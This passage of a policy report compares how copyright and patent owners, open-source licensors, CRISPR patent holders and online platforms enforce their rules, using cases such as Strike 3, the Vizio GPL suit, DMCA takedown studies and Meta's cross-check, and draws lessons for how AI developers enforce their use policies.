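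Strike 3 Holdings, which owns about 2,000 adult films, has since made file-sharing suits work by suing one defendant at a time. All owners combined filed 1,019 such suits in 2017, while Strike 3 alone filed 2,788 in 2022, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3 Filed a Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits This Year* (2022). It filed more than 3,900 in 2024. In 2025 it filed about 4,090, calculated from the number and percentage of closed cases in TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025). The company has filed more than 20,000 suits since 2017, including over 100 in one week of April 2026, according to Russell Firm's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Lawsuits Across the* (2026).

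Filing the 2025 suits would have cost about $1.7 million at the standard federal fee of $405 each, plus fees for lawyers and investigators. Legal experts estimated that Strike 3's settlements could bring in $20 million to $30 million a year, according to WDEF's *Porn Company Files Thousands Of Lawsuits Against Its Own Viewers*. Filing fees alone are therefore too low to discourage an owner whose defendants nearly always settle.

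Judges disagree about whether they may stop such an owner. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington refused to let Strike 3 identify a defendant and compared its methods to extortion. An appeals court reversed him in 2020 because he should not have given weight to the films' pornographic content or assumed the worst about Strike 3's tactics. An owner with a plausible claim can generally go ahead with a suit even if a judge distrusts its motives.

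### Patent owners and companies with cash

Some businesses buy patents and make their money by demanding payment from companies they accuse of infringement. Critics call these businesses patent trolls, and researchers call them non-practising entities or patent assertion entities. According to figures from 2010 and 2012 that Sag cites, patent aggregators and holding companies had targeted nearly 38% of all patent defendants.

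*Patent Trolls* (2019), by the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers, compared patent suits with the accounts of publicly traded American companies. It found that non-practising entities tend to sue companies with a lot of cash. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's cash roughly doubled its chance of being sued by one. The source of the cash made almost no difference, even when it was an unrelated line of business. Cash did not have this effect on suits by companies that make products, or on other kinds of litigation.

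Any sensible plaintiff prefers a defendant who can pay, so targeting companies with cash does not prove that the claims were bad. But Cohen, Gurun and Kominers also found signs that these entities chose defendants who would struggle to fight back, such as companies already busy with other lawsuits. Companies that settled or lost went on to do less research and development than companies whose cases were dismissed.

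A 2016 FTC study of 22 patent assertion entities, which had to hand over confidential business records, found another sign of abuse. The study distinguished firms that raised money to buy large collections of patents from those that sued first and settled soon after. Most licences sold by the second group cost less than $300,000, which is roughly the least a company would spend defending the early stages of a patent suit. Like the people Strike 3 sues, the companies sued by this group could save money by paying even if they expected to win.

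Estimates of the total cost vary much more. The economist James Bessen and the law professor Michael Meurer estimated that disputes with non-practising entities cost American companies $29 billion in 2011. They extrapolated from a survey of about 80 companies, using a litigation database from RPX, a firm that sells protection against such suits.

The law professors David Schwartz and Jay Kesan objected that the companies were not a random sample, since RPX had recruited them from its own contacts. They also pointed out that much of the $29 billion consisted of payments to patent owners. Those payments hurt the companies that make them, but they transfer money rather than destroy it, just as the developer in the invented lawsuit gains customers that its rival loses. Some of the money may reward inventors. The cost to society is less than $29 billion if it includes only legal bills and wasted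 time, but including the research that companies abandoned would raise it.

Researchers disagree about whether patent trolling was increasing. Sag cites one count in which trolls' share of patent lawsuits rose from 29% in 2010 to 62% in 2012, and another in which their share of the people and companies involved barely changed. A 2011 law required patent owners to sue unrelated defendants separately, so a dispute with 20 companies that once counted as one lawsuit now counted as 20. An AI developer's enforcement totals could mislead in the same way if it changed how it counts accounts.

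### Infringement that owners leave alone

Most copyright infringement never leads to a lawsuit. In a 2008 article, the legal scholar Tim Wu used the term "tolerated use" for infringement that an owner may know about but does nothing to stop. Wu wrote that owners hold back because suing may cost more than it recovers, or may anger fans. The infringement may also help the owner, as when a fan website keeps people interested in a television series between seasons.

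Tolerated use benefits the public because copyright law forbids much harmless activity. A law that required owners to pursue every infringement would end much fan fiction and many home videos with a song playing in the background. But people who rely on tolerance have no right to it. *Star Trek* fans made films for decades with little interference from the studios that owned the series. Then in December 2015 Paramount and CBS sued the makers of *Axanar*, a fan film that had raised more than $1 million from supporters. The studios may have had good reason to treat it differently, since it was much more ambitious than most fan films. But the filmmakers had no published rule on how much money they could raise.

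In June 2016, the studios published guidelines promising not to object to amateur films that met certain conditions, including limits of 15 minutes per story segment and $50,000 in donations. Wu had proposed something similar, in which owners publish "no action" policies that describe the infringements they will ignore. Such a policy reduces inconsistency because outsiders can compare each lawsuit with it. It gives less protection if the owner has a change of mind, and the studios reserved the right to withdraw their guidelines at any time.

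The law offers only limited help to someone who relied on an owner's years of silence. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), a screenwriter's daughter sued over the film *Raging Bull* about 18 years after she first could have. The Supreme Court held that her delay did not bar a claim for damages from the three years before she sued. A defendant may still have a defence if the owner misled them into thinking it would not sue, but silence alone is usually not enough.

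### One programmer's suits over Linux

Open-source licences are a closer parallel to AI use rules, because they make software available to everyone on conditions that the owner can choose to enforce or not. The General Public License (GPL), which covers the operating system Linux, lets a company sell products that contain the software if it also offers customers the source code, the human-readable version of the program. Thousands of programmers have contributed to Linux, and the many who kept the copyright in their code might each be able to sue a company that breaks the licence.

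Patrick McHardy, a German programmer who had helped lead work on Linux's network filtering, used this right to demand money from dozens of companies. He would first find a small breach and ask the company to sign a promise not to repeat it, with a penalty for each future breach. Few companies thought signing would cost them much. McHardy then found another breach, which was easy in a large company's products, and demanded the penalty.

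These claims enforced the terms of the licence but did little to get source code to users, which is the licence's purpose. They also made companies more nervous about using Linux. McHardy's colleagues suspended him from their project in 2016. In 2018 he dropped a case in a Cologne appeals court after the judges expressed doubts about it. A settlement the project announced in 2022 requires a majority of its leading developers to approve any enforcement over the project's software.

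Other Linux developers had meanwhile given up some of their own power. Under version 2 of the GPL, a company that breaks the licence loses its rights immediately and has no guaranteed way to get them back. In October 2017 more than 100 developers signed a statement promising that a company would get its rights back permanently if it fixed its first breach within 30 days of a developer's complaint. Several large companies, including Google, IBM and Red Hat, soon made similar promises about their own software.

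The promise removes much of the threat that a profit-seeking enforcer depends on, while still allowing suits against companies that refuse to comply. But it binds only those who signed it. The settlement with McHardy did more to stop the abuse because it meant that one person could no longer decide alone whether to sue.

### Whether a buyer may enforce an open-source licence

Open-source licences have the opposite problem, because many breaches never lead a copyright owner to sue. Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that promotes open-source software, received its first report about Vizio televisions in 2012, according to the talk *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*. The charity bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found Linux inside but no offer of the source code. Vizio later sent incomplete code six times, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake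 the smart TV ad industry* (2026), and the charity sued in October 2021.

The charity had already succeeded with ordinary lawsuits. In 2009 it sued 14 electronics companies over similar breaches. Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again* reported that 13 had settled or were in promising talks by the time a court ruled against the last, Westinghouse, which had failed to comply. The charity sued Vizio, however, as a customer. It argued that buyers are third-party beneficiaries of the licence, meaning outsiders who may enforce a contract because it was made for their benefit. It asked for the source code and no money, so it is unlikely to be a troll.

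Vizio argued, as Anthropic later did against Reddit, that copyright law preempted the claim. A federal judge rejected this argument in May 2022 because the duty to hand over source code is a separate promise that copyright law does not contain (LWN, 2022). A California judge also rejected it in December 2023 and let the charity pursue its claim as a beneficiary (DLA Piper, 2024).

These rulings help AI developers less than they might seem to, because the GPL requires a company to do something extra, while most AI use restrictions forbid a use. A ban on impersonation could still count as a promise separate from copyright, but a ban on copying a model's outputs looks much more like a copyright restriction.

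FOSS Force (2025) reported that the California judge tentatively sided with the charity in December 2025. By February 2026 the judge had decided that a jury must hear the case. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that buyers' right to enforce the licence depends partly on disputed evidence about what the licence was meant to do. The charity also claims that Vizio promised it the code directly, through a menu on the television, but the two sides disagree about who accepted that offer and when. The judge also ruled that Vizio does not have to let customers reinstall modified software.

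This remedy can also be slow. In this case, the court postponed the trial from January 2026 to 10 August 2026 because an older case needed more time (Kühn 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). No verdict appears to have been published by early December. Even a win might not bring much money, since Baker Botts notes that a buyer may find it hard to prove a financial loss.

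A German buyer of an AVM router sued the manufacturer with funding from the charity Software Freedom Conservancy and won the ability to repair and reinstall the router's software, according to the charity's *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025). AVM did not appeal.

### Ethical limits in CRISPR licences

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR, a method of editing genes. It uses them to forbid some applications for ethical reasons. Its 2016 licence to the agricultural company Monsanto ruled out gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. It also banned work on tobacco products and seeds designed to produce sterile plants, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. The Broad's licences separately forbid changing the DNA of human embryos or reproductive cells.

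The Broad Institute's licence restrictions are probably the closest patent equivalent to an AI use restriction, because they protect people other than the owner. The Broad is not publicly known to have sued a licensee or ended a licence over one of them. Licensees may be obeying them, since the Broad negotiates with a limited number of companies, which have reputations to protect and would lose a valuable technology if it revoked their licence. But breaches inside a company's laboratory would also be hard to detect, and a patent owner has little financial reason to look for them.

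In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, the best-known example of what the embryo rule is meant to prevent. A Chinese court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice, and the case did not involve patent licences. Patents also expire after about 20 years, so the limits in these licences will lapse even if the ethical objections remain.

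### Misuse, legal fees and criminal law

Copyright and patent law contain several protections against abusive owners. One is the misuse defence, under which a court refuses to enforce a copyright or patent while its owner is using it to control something the law does not give them. In the 1990 software case involving a 99-year ban on competition, the court refused to enforce the copyright on this ground even though the defendants had never agreed to the ban, so the defence can protect people outside the contract.

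The misuse defence offers much less protection against an owner who sues selectively or seeks quick settlements. Congress has provided that a patent owner otherwise entitled to relief does not commit misuse merely by enforcing the patent or refusing to license it. The defence also helps only defendants who stay in court long enough to raise it.

Fee-shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, could help defendants pay for a defence, but American patent law allows it only in "exceptional" cases. Courts used to require a winning defendant to show that the lawsuit was both baseless and brought in bad faith, unless the patent owner had misbehaved in some other way. The Supreme Court relaxed this test in *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* (2014). A case now qualifies if it stands out from others because the loser's position was unusually weak or because the loser litigated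 unreasonably.

Judges granted a larger share of fee requests after the decision. But most patent cases settle before anyone can request fees, and a company that owns only a few patents may be unable to pay a fee award. Someone wrongly accused of illegal downloading faces a similar problem. If a defence costs $15,000 and a settlement $3,000, even a defendant who is certain to win saves money on average by fighting only if the chance of recovering the full fees is above 80%.

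In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued the owner of an adult care home whose residents and visitors could use its internet connection. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the owner was not an infringer merely for being the registered subscriber, as TorrentFreak's *Copyright Troll Files Over 1000 Piracy Lawsuits in Half a Year* (2019) explains. The court also upheld an award of about $17,000 in fees, which covered some of the owner's costs. The ruling made weak cases riskier to bring, but Strike 3's filings have since reached record levels.

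Courts and prosecutors have been more effective against fraud. Righthaven, a company that sued bloggers for reposting newspaper articles, collapsed after judges found that it had acquired only a right to sue and no real copyright. According to Sag, the newspapers would probably have ignored or tolerated many of these infringements. John Steele, a lawyer at Prenda Law, pleaded guilty to crimes that included helping to put films online to catch people who downloaded them. Techdirt's *Prenda May Be Dead, But Copyright Trolling Still Going Strong* (2017) reported that other owners kept suing. They did not need to lie about owning their films, so prosecuting fraud would not stop them.

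### Promises to license on fair terms

Patent owners sometimes make public promises that limit their discretion. Wi-Fi devices, for example, can communicate because their manufacturers all follow the same technical standard. Once manufacturers have built the standard into their products, the owner of a patent on an essential part of it could demand almost any price. Standards organisations therefore ask owners to promise to license their patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

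Motorola had made such promises for patents on Wi-Fi and video compression. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox games console, which could have amounted to billions of dollars a year. Microsoft had received no promise from Motorola directly, but the courts let it sue as a third-party beneficiary of Motorola's promises to the standards organisations. After a trial in 2012, a judge calculated a fair price of about half a cent per unit for the video patents and about 3.5 cents per Xbox for the Wi-Fi patents.

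A jury then awarded Microsoft $14.5 million for Motorola's breach of its promise. Most of it covered the cost of moving a warehouse out of Germany, where Motorola had tried to block Microsoft's sales. An appeals court upheld the award in 2015, nearly five years after the case began. Microsoft succeeded in enforcing the promise, but it could afford the long litigation and had a great deal to gain.

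In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helped smaller firms by holding a patent owner to an earlier licensing promise. National Semiconductor had promised in 1994 to license a patented networking technology for a single payment of $1,000 per company. The patents later passed to N-Data, which knew about the promise but demanded much more. The FTC accused N-Data of unfair competition and an unfair business practice, but did not claim that it had broken the main antitrust statute. N-Data agreed to an order that required it to offer the original terms before suing.

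The FTC case showed that a promise can still matter after the company that made it sells the business, and that companies relying on the promise may not have to bring their own lawsuits. But the commissioners approved the case by only three votes to two, and because N-Data settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

Such promises also matter when the patent owner sues. In 2020 a jury ordered Apple to pay $506 million to Optis, a group of patent-holding companies. The judge ordered a new trial on damages because the jury had not heard evidence about the duty to license, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Beats Optis Wireless Patent Claims in New Verdict*. In February 2026 another jury found for Apple, and Optis said it would challenge the verdict.

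### What carries over to AI developers

The biggest difference from AI developers is that copyright and patent owners need a court to force anyone to stop or pay. Strike 3 cannot even learn a downloader's name without a judge's permission, while the developer of a hosted model can close an account on its own. The rule on IP addresses, the misuse defence and fee-shifting depend on a judge seeing the case, so they offer little protection against a wrongful ban. A banned user could sue the developer, but would have to pay for the lawsuit and get past terms that limit damages or require arbitration.

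Developers have less reason than the film companies did to seek settlements. Closing an account brings in no money, and breaking an acceptable use policy does not carry damages of $150,000 per violation. The risk is greater with open-weight models if courts decide that developers own a copyright in the weights. People who adapt Stable Diffusion often pass on its use restrictions, and some might claim a right to enforce them. One of them could then look for minor breaches by large companies, as McHardy did. Promising users 30 days to fix a first breach would remove much of the profit from such claims, and developers could add that promise to standard licences now.

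Tolerated use, in which an owner knows of a violation but doesn't act on it, works almost the same way for AI models. A robotics company that uses a model in a way the developer's policy technically forbids is in the same position as the makers of the Star Trek fan film *Axanar*, except that the developer can cut off the company's access overnight. Published exceptions would help both the company and the filmmakers.

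But a copyright owner that ignores an infringement usually gives up its own money, while a developer that ignores a fake nude image leaves someone else to suffer. Wu's argument for tolerance therefore supports leniency towards harm reduction or safety research much better than leniency towards abuse of strangers.

Someone shown in a fake nude might try to enforce the developer's ban on such images as a third-party beneficiary, as Microsoft did with Motorola's promises. Microsoft was one of the companies those promises were meant to help, and Vizio's customers can point to a licence that mentions giving them source code. But the person in the image would have to show that the ban was meant to give them a right to sue. A developer could prevent such suits by stating in its terms that outsiders have no rights under them.

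## How online platforms have applied their own rules

Online platforms such as YouTube and Facebook are a closer comparison for developers of hosted AI models, because they too can delete a post or close an account without a court order. They have used this power for much longer than AI developers have, and European law now regulates how they use it.

### How a copyright takedown works

Most American copyright disputes over users' posts never reach a court. Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can send a website a notice that identifies the work and the post that copies it. The website does not have to search for infringement itself, and if it removes the post promptly, it generally does not owe damages for its user's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this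 a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies.

Websites have a financial reason to comply even with weak copyright notices. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, while a single post may earn the website a few cents. Suppose its lawyer sees a 1% chance that a court would find the post infringing and award the full amount. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of $1,500, while removing it costs almost nothing because the user is very unlikely to sue. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders. One company told them it was "betting the company" whenever it rejected a notice.

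The user can answer with a counter-notice. The website must restore the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. But the counter-notice must include the user's name, address and telephone number and their consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains. The website forwards the counter-notice to the person who complained. One company described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had complained about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived.

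Only one of the companies and copyright owners in the study received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Some said users were too frightened to send one. Copyright owners, by contrast, complained that pirates in countries such as Russia and Ukraine sent false counter-notices because they knew nobody would sue them there.

### How often the notices are wrong

Urban and colleagues worked with a team of law students to check by hand whether 1,826 removal requests were sound. They drew the sample at random from 108 million requests that companies, mainly Google, had given to a public archive between May and October 2013. In about one request in 25, the targeted material was plainly not the work that the sender named. One sender wanted Google to remove a song by the singer Usher but targeted the film *House of Usher*. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the requests from those six months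 had the same flaw.

More than a quarter of the requests (28.4%) were of questionable validity. Some did not clearly identify the work, and about one in 14 targeted a possible fair use. A court might still have ruled for many of these senders. But the researchers may also have missed errors, because they could no longer see the material in 26% of cases and generally assumed that those requests were valid.

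Nearly all the requests went to Google's web search, so the study shows little about error rates elsewhere. Google also helped pay for the research, though Urban and colleagues say no funder directed it or saw the results before publication. A critic on a University of Akron blog called the study overblown and its data incomplete.

Software sent all the requests in that sample, but people made mistakes too. The researchers read another 1,732 requests to Google's image search, which mostly came from individuals and small businesses, and found problems with 70.2% of them. One person had sent more than half of the requests, and without those the figure was 36.8%. Karaganis told TorrentFreak (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*) that automation causes harm by making the volume too large for people to review. Google was then acting on 97.5% of requests, so it probably honoured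 most of the questionable ones. In 2025 it processed more than five billion requests, many of them for pages that were not in its index, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*.

Copyright takedown notices can also be used to attack a company. Some platforms, notably those offering music, told Urban and colleagues about sudden floods of notices that they saw as retaliation or an attempt to control who could enter the market. Notices to Google also rose sharply in 2012, just after the defeat of an anti-piracy bill that Google had opposed. Copyright owners denied retaliating and said they were testing whether removals from search results worked. Urban and colleagues think there is evidence of both motives.

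### Automated claims on YouTube

YouTube handles most copyright claims through its own system, Content ID. Owners of large catalogues upload copies of their works, and software compares new videos with them. When a video matches, the owner can block it, collect its advertising revenue or only track how many people watch it. Other copyright owners can request removals through a public web form.

YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before. These claims made up over 99% of all copyright actions on the site (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*).

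| | Content ID | Public web form |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holders who used it in 2025 | 4,454 | 295,531 |
| Claims or removals that uploaders contested | 12.8 million | about 267,000 |
| Share contested | 0.51% | 9.9% |

Uploaders won 67% of the Content ID disputes. Uploaders who appealed after a copyright owner rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the owner had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

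Not all of these victories mean that the claim was wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that an uploader also wins if the owner ignores the dispute for 30 days. The number of undisputed claims that were wrong is even harder to estimate. Uploaders won disputes over about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. The error rate would be 0.35% if all those claims were wrong and every undisputed claim was right, but 67% if undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones. The real rate is probably much closer to 0.35%, because uploaders with a good case have more reason to object. But in over 90% of claims, owners left the video up and took the advertising revenue, so an uploader who earned little from a video might not dispute even a bad claim.

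Outsiders can test a platform's enforcement system without access to the company's records. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube to measure how accurately its Content ID system treats different types of copyrighted work.

YouTube's staff judged that more than 6% of removal requests through the web form were probably false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other tools. Limiting powerful tools to approved users therefore seems to reduce fraud, but it also leaves small musicians with weaker tools than record companies have for finding copies of their work.

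### Why false notices seldom cost the sender anything

Section 512(f) of the Act lets a user sue someone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice, but courts have interpreted "knowingly" so narrowly that users almost always lose. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2015), a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. They need only sincerely believe their conclusion, even if it is unreasonable.

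A Massachusetts case shows how easily a sender can meet this standard. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists, posted short clips from a local station's recordings of city government meetings. In September 2023 the station sent YouTube notices about 15 of the clips. YouTube removed the clips and disabled the group's account days before a local election. A U.S. District Court (2025) let the journalists' claim go ahead, but later ruled that the station had acted in good faith. The employee who sent the notices had read about fair use and watched a short video on it. According to EFF, a digital rights group that represents the journalists and plans to appeal, the court said the law did not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis".

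In another case, a judge in New York held a full trial and called the dispute close, but the user still lost. *In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”* (2025), published on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, concludes that success is almost impossible under the current standard. Some courts have begun to count wilful blindness as knowledge, which could help users a little. The video game company Bungie won a case, described in *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, but the sender had admitted sending the notices knowing he had no authority to do so.

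Even a user who wins can recover only proven losses. Urban and colleagues propose making senders swear that their claims are accurate, lowering the standard for suing them and raising the penalty. They would also let posts return without the ten-day wait. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule for intimate images has no counter-notice procedure and no penalty of its own for false requests. It helps victims quickly but gives someone whose lawful picture is removed even less protection than copyright law does.

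### Special treatment for prominent accounts

Platforms also write and enforce rules that no law requires, and the best evidence that they enforce them unevenly comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2021 that a programme called cross-check exempted prominent users from some or all of Meta's rules. The programme covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

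Meta normally removed an ordinary user's post as soon as it identified a breach. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until someone reviewed it again, which took more than five days on average. The reviewers could also apply exceptions that were seldom considered for ordinary users' posts. The *Journal* reported that the footballer Neymar posted nude images of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. Cross-check kept moderators from removing the images for more than a day, and tens of millions of people saw them.

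Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) defends cross-check as a way to avoid removing posts by mistake. This aim is reasonable, since wrongly deleting a post by a head of government or a large newspaper affects many readers. But the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, concluded in December 2022 that the programme seemed designed mainly to serve business interests. Meta had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, but less clear ones for journalists and civil society groups. It also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its other decisions.

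Meta's programme closely resembles the invented example of the customer who pays $2 million a year and keeps an account that a small customer would lose, except that Meta delayed enforcement and did not always cancel it. When an image spreads within hours, a five-day delay can do nearly as much harm as cancelling enforcement.

The Board made 32 recommendations. It asked Meta to hide serious violations while the extra review took place, but did not ask it to abolish the review. It also wanted business partners to lose their protection if they often broke the rules. Meta agreed to separate business accounts from public-interest ones where it could, but refused to let users apply for protection, arguing that people would try to exploit the system. For security reasons, it also refused to tell users that they were on a list. The company said that economic considerations would "inevitably be a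 factor" in its work. In April 2024 it renamed the part of the programme that covers listed accounts.

### Removals by group

Platforms can also enforce their rules unevenly without a list of favoured accounts. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

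| Group | Content removed | Account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference from white users | 16% |
| White | No significant difference from Black users | 10% |

Haimson and colleagues then analysed 207 longer responses from transgender, Black and conservative users. Conservatives more often described losing posts that contained misinformation or hate speech, which broke the sites' rules. Transgender users more often lost posts, such as educational material about surgery, that a site had classed as adult although they seemed to follow its guidelines. Black users more often lost posts about racism.

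The researchers could not see the sites' records or confirm that any removal had happened. The survey asked only about removals that people disagreed with, so the answers also depend on users' opinions of the rules. Someone who accepts a site's rules will report fewer unfair removals. The survey deliberately included more people from some minorities, so its overall rates do not describe American users in general. For many of the posts, the researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, had to judge from users' descriptions whether the rules had been broken.

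The figures for conservatives show why a difference in removal rates does not prove inconsistency. If one group breaks a rule more often, a platform that enforces the rule evenly will still remove more of that group's posts. Tech Policy Press reviewed the research and found little evidence that platforms disproportionately moderate conservatives' posts. To find inconsistency, a researcher needs to compare similar posts by different people, and usually only the platform has enough data to do that. Haimson and colleagues cite press reports that Facebook's own researchers tested a proposed system for Instagram in 2019 and found it was 50% more likely to automatically disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers reportedly stopped the research and later introduced a similar system without testing it for racial bias.

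### Meta's decision to enforce less

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using software to look for less serious violations and would generally wait for users to report them. It kept automated searches for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta said that it had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

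The company later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. An increase of 0.01 percentage points means another million views of such content for every ten billion views overall.

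Meta produced all these figures itself. It loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, so some posts it would once have removed no longer counted as violations. The figures still suggest a trade-off, in which fewer wrongful removals came with somewhat more abuse.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It lets platforms write their own rules within the law but regulates how they enforce them.

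| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 14 | Explain its rules clearly and apply them in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with regard for users' rights |
| 17 | Tell a user why it removed or demoted a post or suspended an account, which rule it relied on and whether software was involved |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not leave the decision to software alone |
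| 21 | Cooperate with an independent, certified dispute body if the user chooses one |

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets people complain to a platform if it leaves up a post they reported, as well as if it wrongly removes a post. A woman who reports a fake nude image of herself could therefore challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. Under Article 21, she could then go to an outside body, which normally charges the platform and costs her little or nothing. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but she can still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

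Users can enforce some of these duties themselves. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by not properly explaining a restriction on a Dutch user, Danny Mekić. X had made him harder to find after he posted about a European proposal on child abuse material. The case shows the value of requiring platforms to give reasons, since users may not otherwise know that a platform has hidden their posts, or why.

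According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems between 2024 and early 2026, and platforms reversed nearly 30% of them. The Commission also reported that outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

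Like YouTube's figures, these rates cover only the decisions that people challenged. At least one outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, also rules for the user by default when a platform does not send it the disputed content, so some reversals reflect the platform's failure to cooperate rather than a wrong decision. Platforms reversed tens of millions of their own decisions, while outside bodies handled only a tiny fraction as many cases. This suggests that an easy internal complaint process helps far more people than an independent body does.

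Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and researchers' access to data. The fine did not address whether X enforced its own rules evenly. In October 2025 the Commission addressed a more closely related problem when it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users properly explain their appeals or support them with evidence.

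Proportionate enforcement is hard to measure, so a regulator can more easily prove that a complaint form is missing than that a platform favours its best customers. The Act's duty to give reasons may eventually help, because researchers can compare the explanations for similar posts. But Article 17 requires reasons only for restrictions, so researchers will still struggle to find the posts that a platform chose not to restrict.

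### When a platform promises to act against abusers

American law has no general equivalent of Article 14. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most claims that treat them as the publisher of users' posts. But in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect a company from a claim that it had broken a promise.

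Yolo let teenagers receive anonymous messages through Snapchat. It told users it would ban them for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who harassed others. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old from Oregon, died by suicide in 2020 after receiving abusive messages through the app. His estate and three other teenagers sued, alleging that Yolo had ignored requests for help and never kept its promise. The court noted that Yolo had no more than ten employees for ten million daily users.

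The court allowed the misrepresentation claims to continue because they were based on what Yolo had said it would do. It rejected claims that the app's anonymity made it a defective product, since those would have held Yolo responsible for users' messages. The decision came before any trial, so the plaintiffs still had to prove that Yolo had misled them.

A promise must be fairly specific to support such a claim. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court rejected a claim based on the dating app's general statement that it was designed to create a "safe and secure environment". Companies can therefore reduce their risk by making vaguer promises or none. The *Yolo* ruling is most useful to people who read the promise and relied on it. A stranger whose picture someone else posts on an app would usually find it harder to show that they relied on the promise.

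### Mistakes at scale and the cost of consistency

Platforms reply that nobody could make so many decisions without errors. Meta told the Oversight Board in 2022 that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day. Two similar posts will also sometimes get different treatment only because different reviewers saw them. A law that punished each mistake would be impossible to obey.

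This explains why there are many mistakes, but not why prominent users should get more protection from them. Cross-check was a deliberate decision about whose posts deserved a second review. A regulator could accept a million random errors and still object to a system that favors business partners, and the Board took roughly that approach.

Platforms also warn that forcing them to be consistent could lead to more removals. Suppose a site has 1,000 nearly identical borderline posts and has removed 600 of them. It can treat them alike by restoring the 600 or by removing the other 400. If it risks a large fine for leaving up an illegal post and nothing for deleting a lawful one, it will probably remove all 1,000. The interviews by Urban and colleagues suggest that copyright law already has this effect. Most research on the problem concerns excessive removal, and the Stanford Center for Internet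 and Society (2021) has called for more data from people harmed by unlawful posts.

The warning applies more strongly to a rule that penalises only failure to act than to the Digital Services Act, which lets users challenge both removals and refusals to remove, and requires platforms to take free expression into account. Meta's changes in 2025 also show that a platform can start leaving more posts up when it thinks its wrongful removals are doing too much harm.

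In the United States, a duty of consistency also faces a constitutional obstacle. A 2021 Florida law required large platforms to apply their standards for removing posts and banning users "in a consistent manner". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to that law and a similar Texas law back to lower courts, but a majority said choosing which posts to include in a feed is generally expression the First Amendment protects. Congress or a state would therefore find it easier to punish a broken promise, as in the *Yolo* case, than to order a platform to treat similar posts alike.

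## How AI developers have enforced their rules on users

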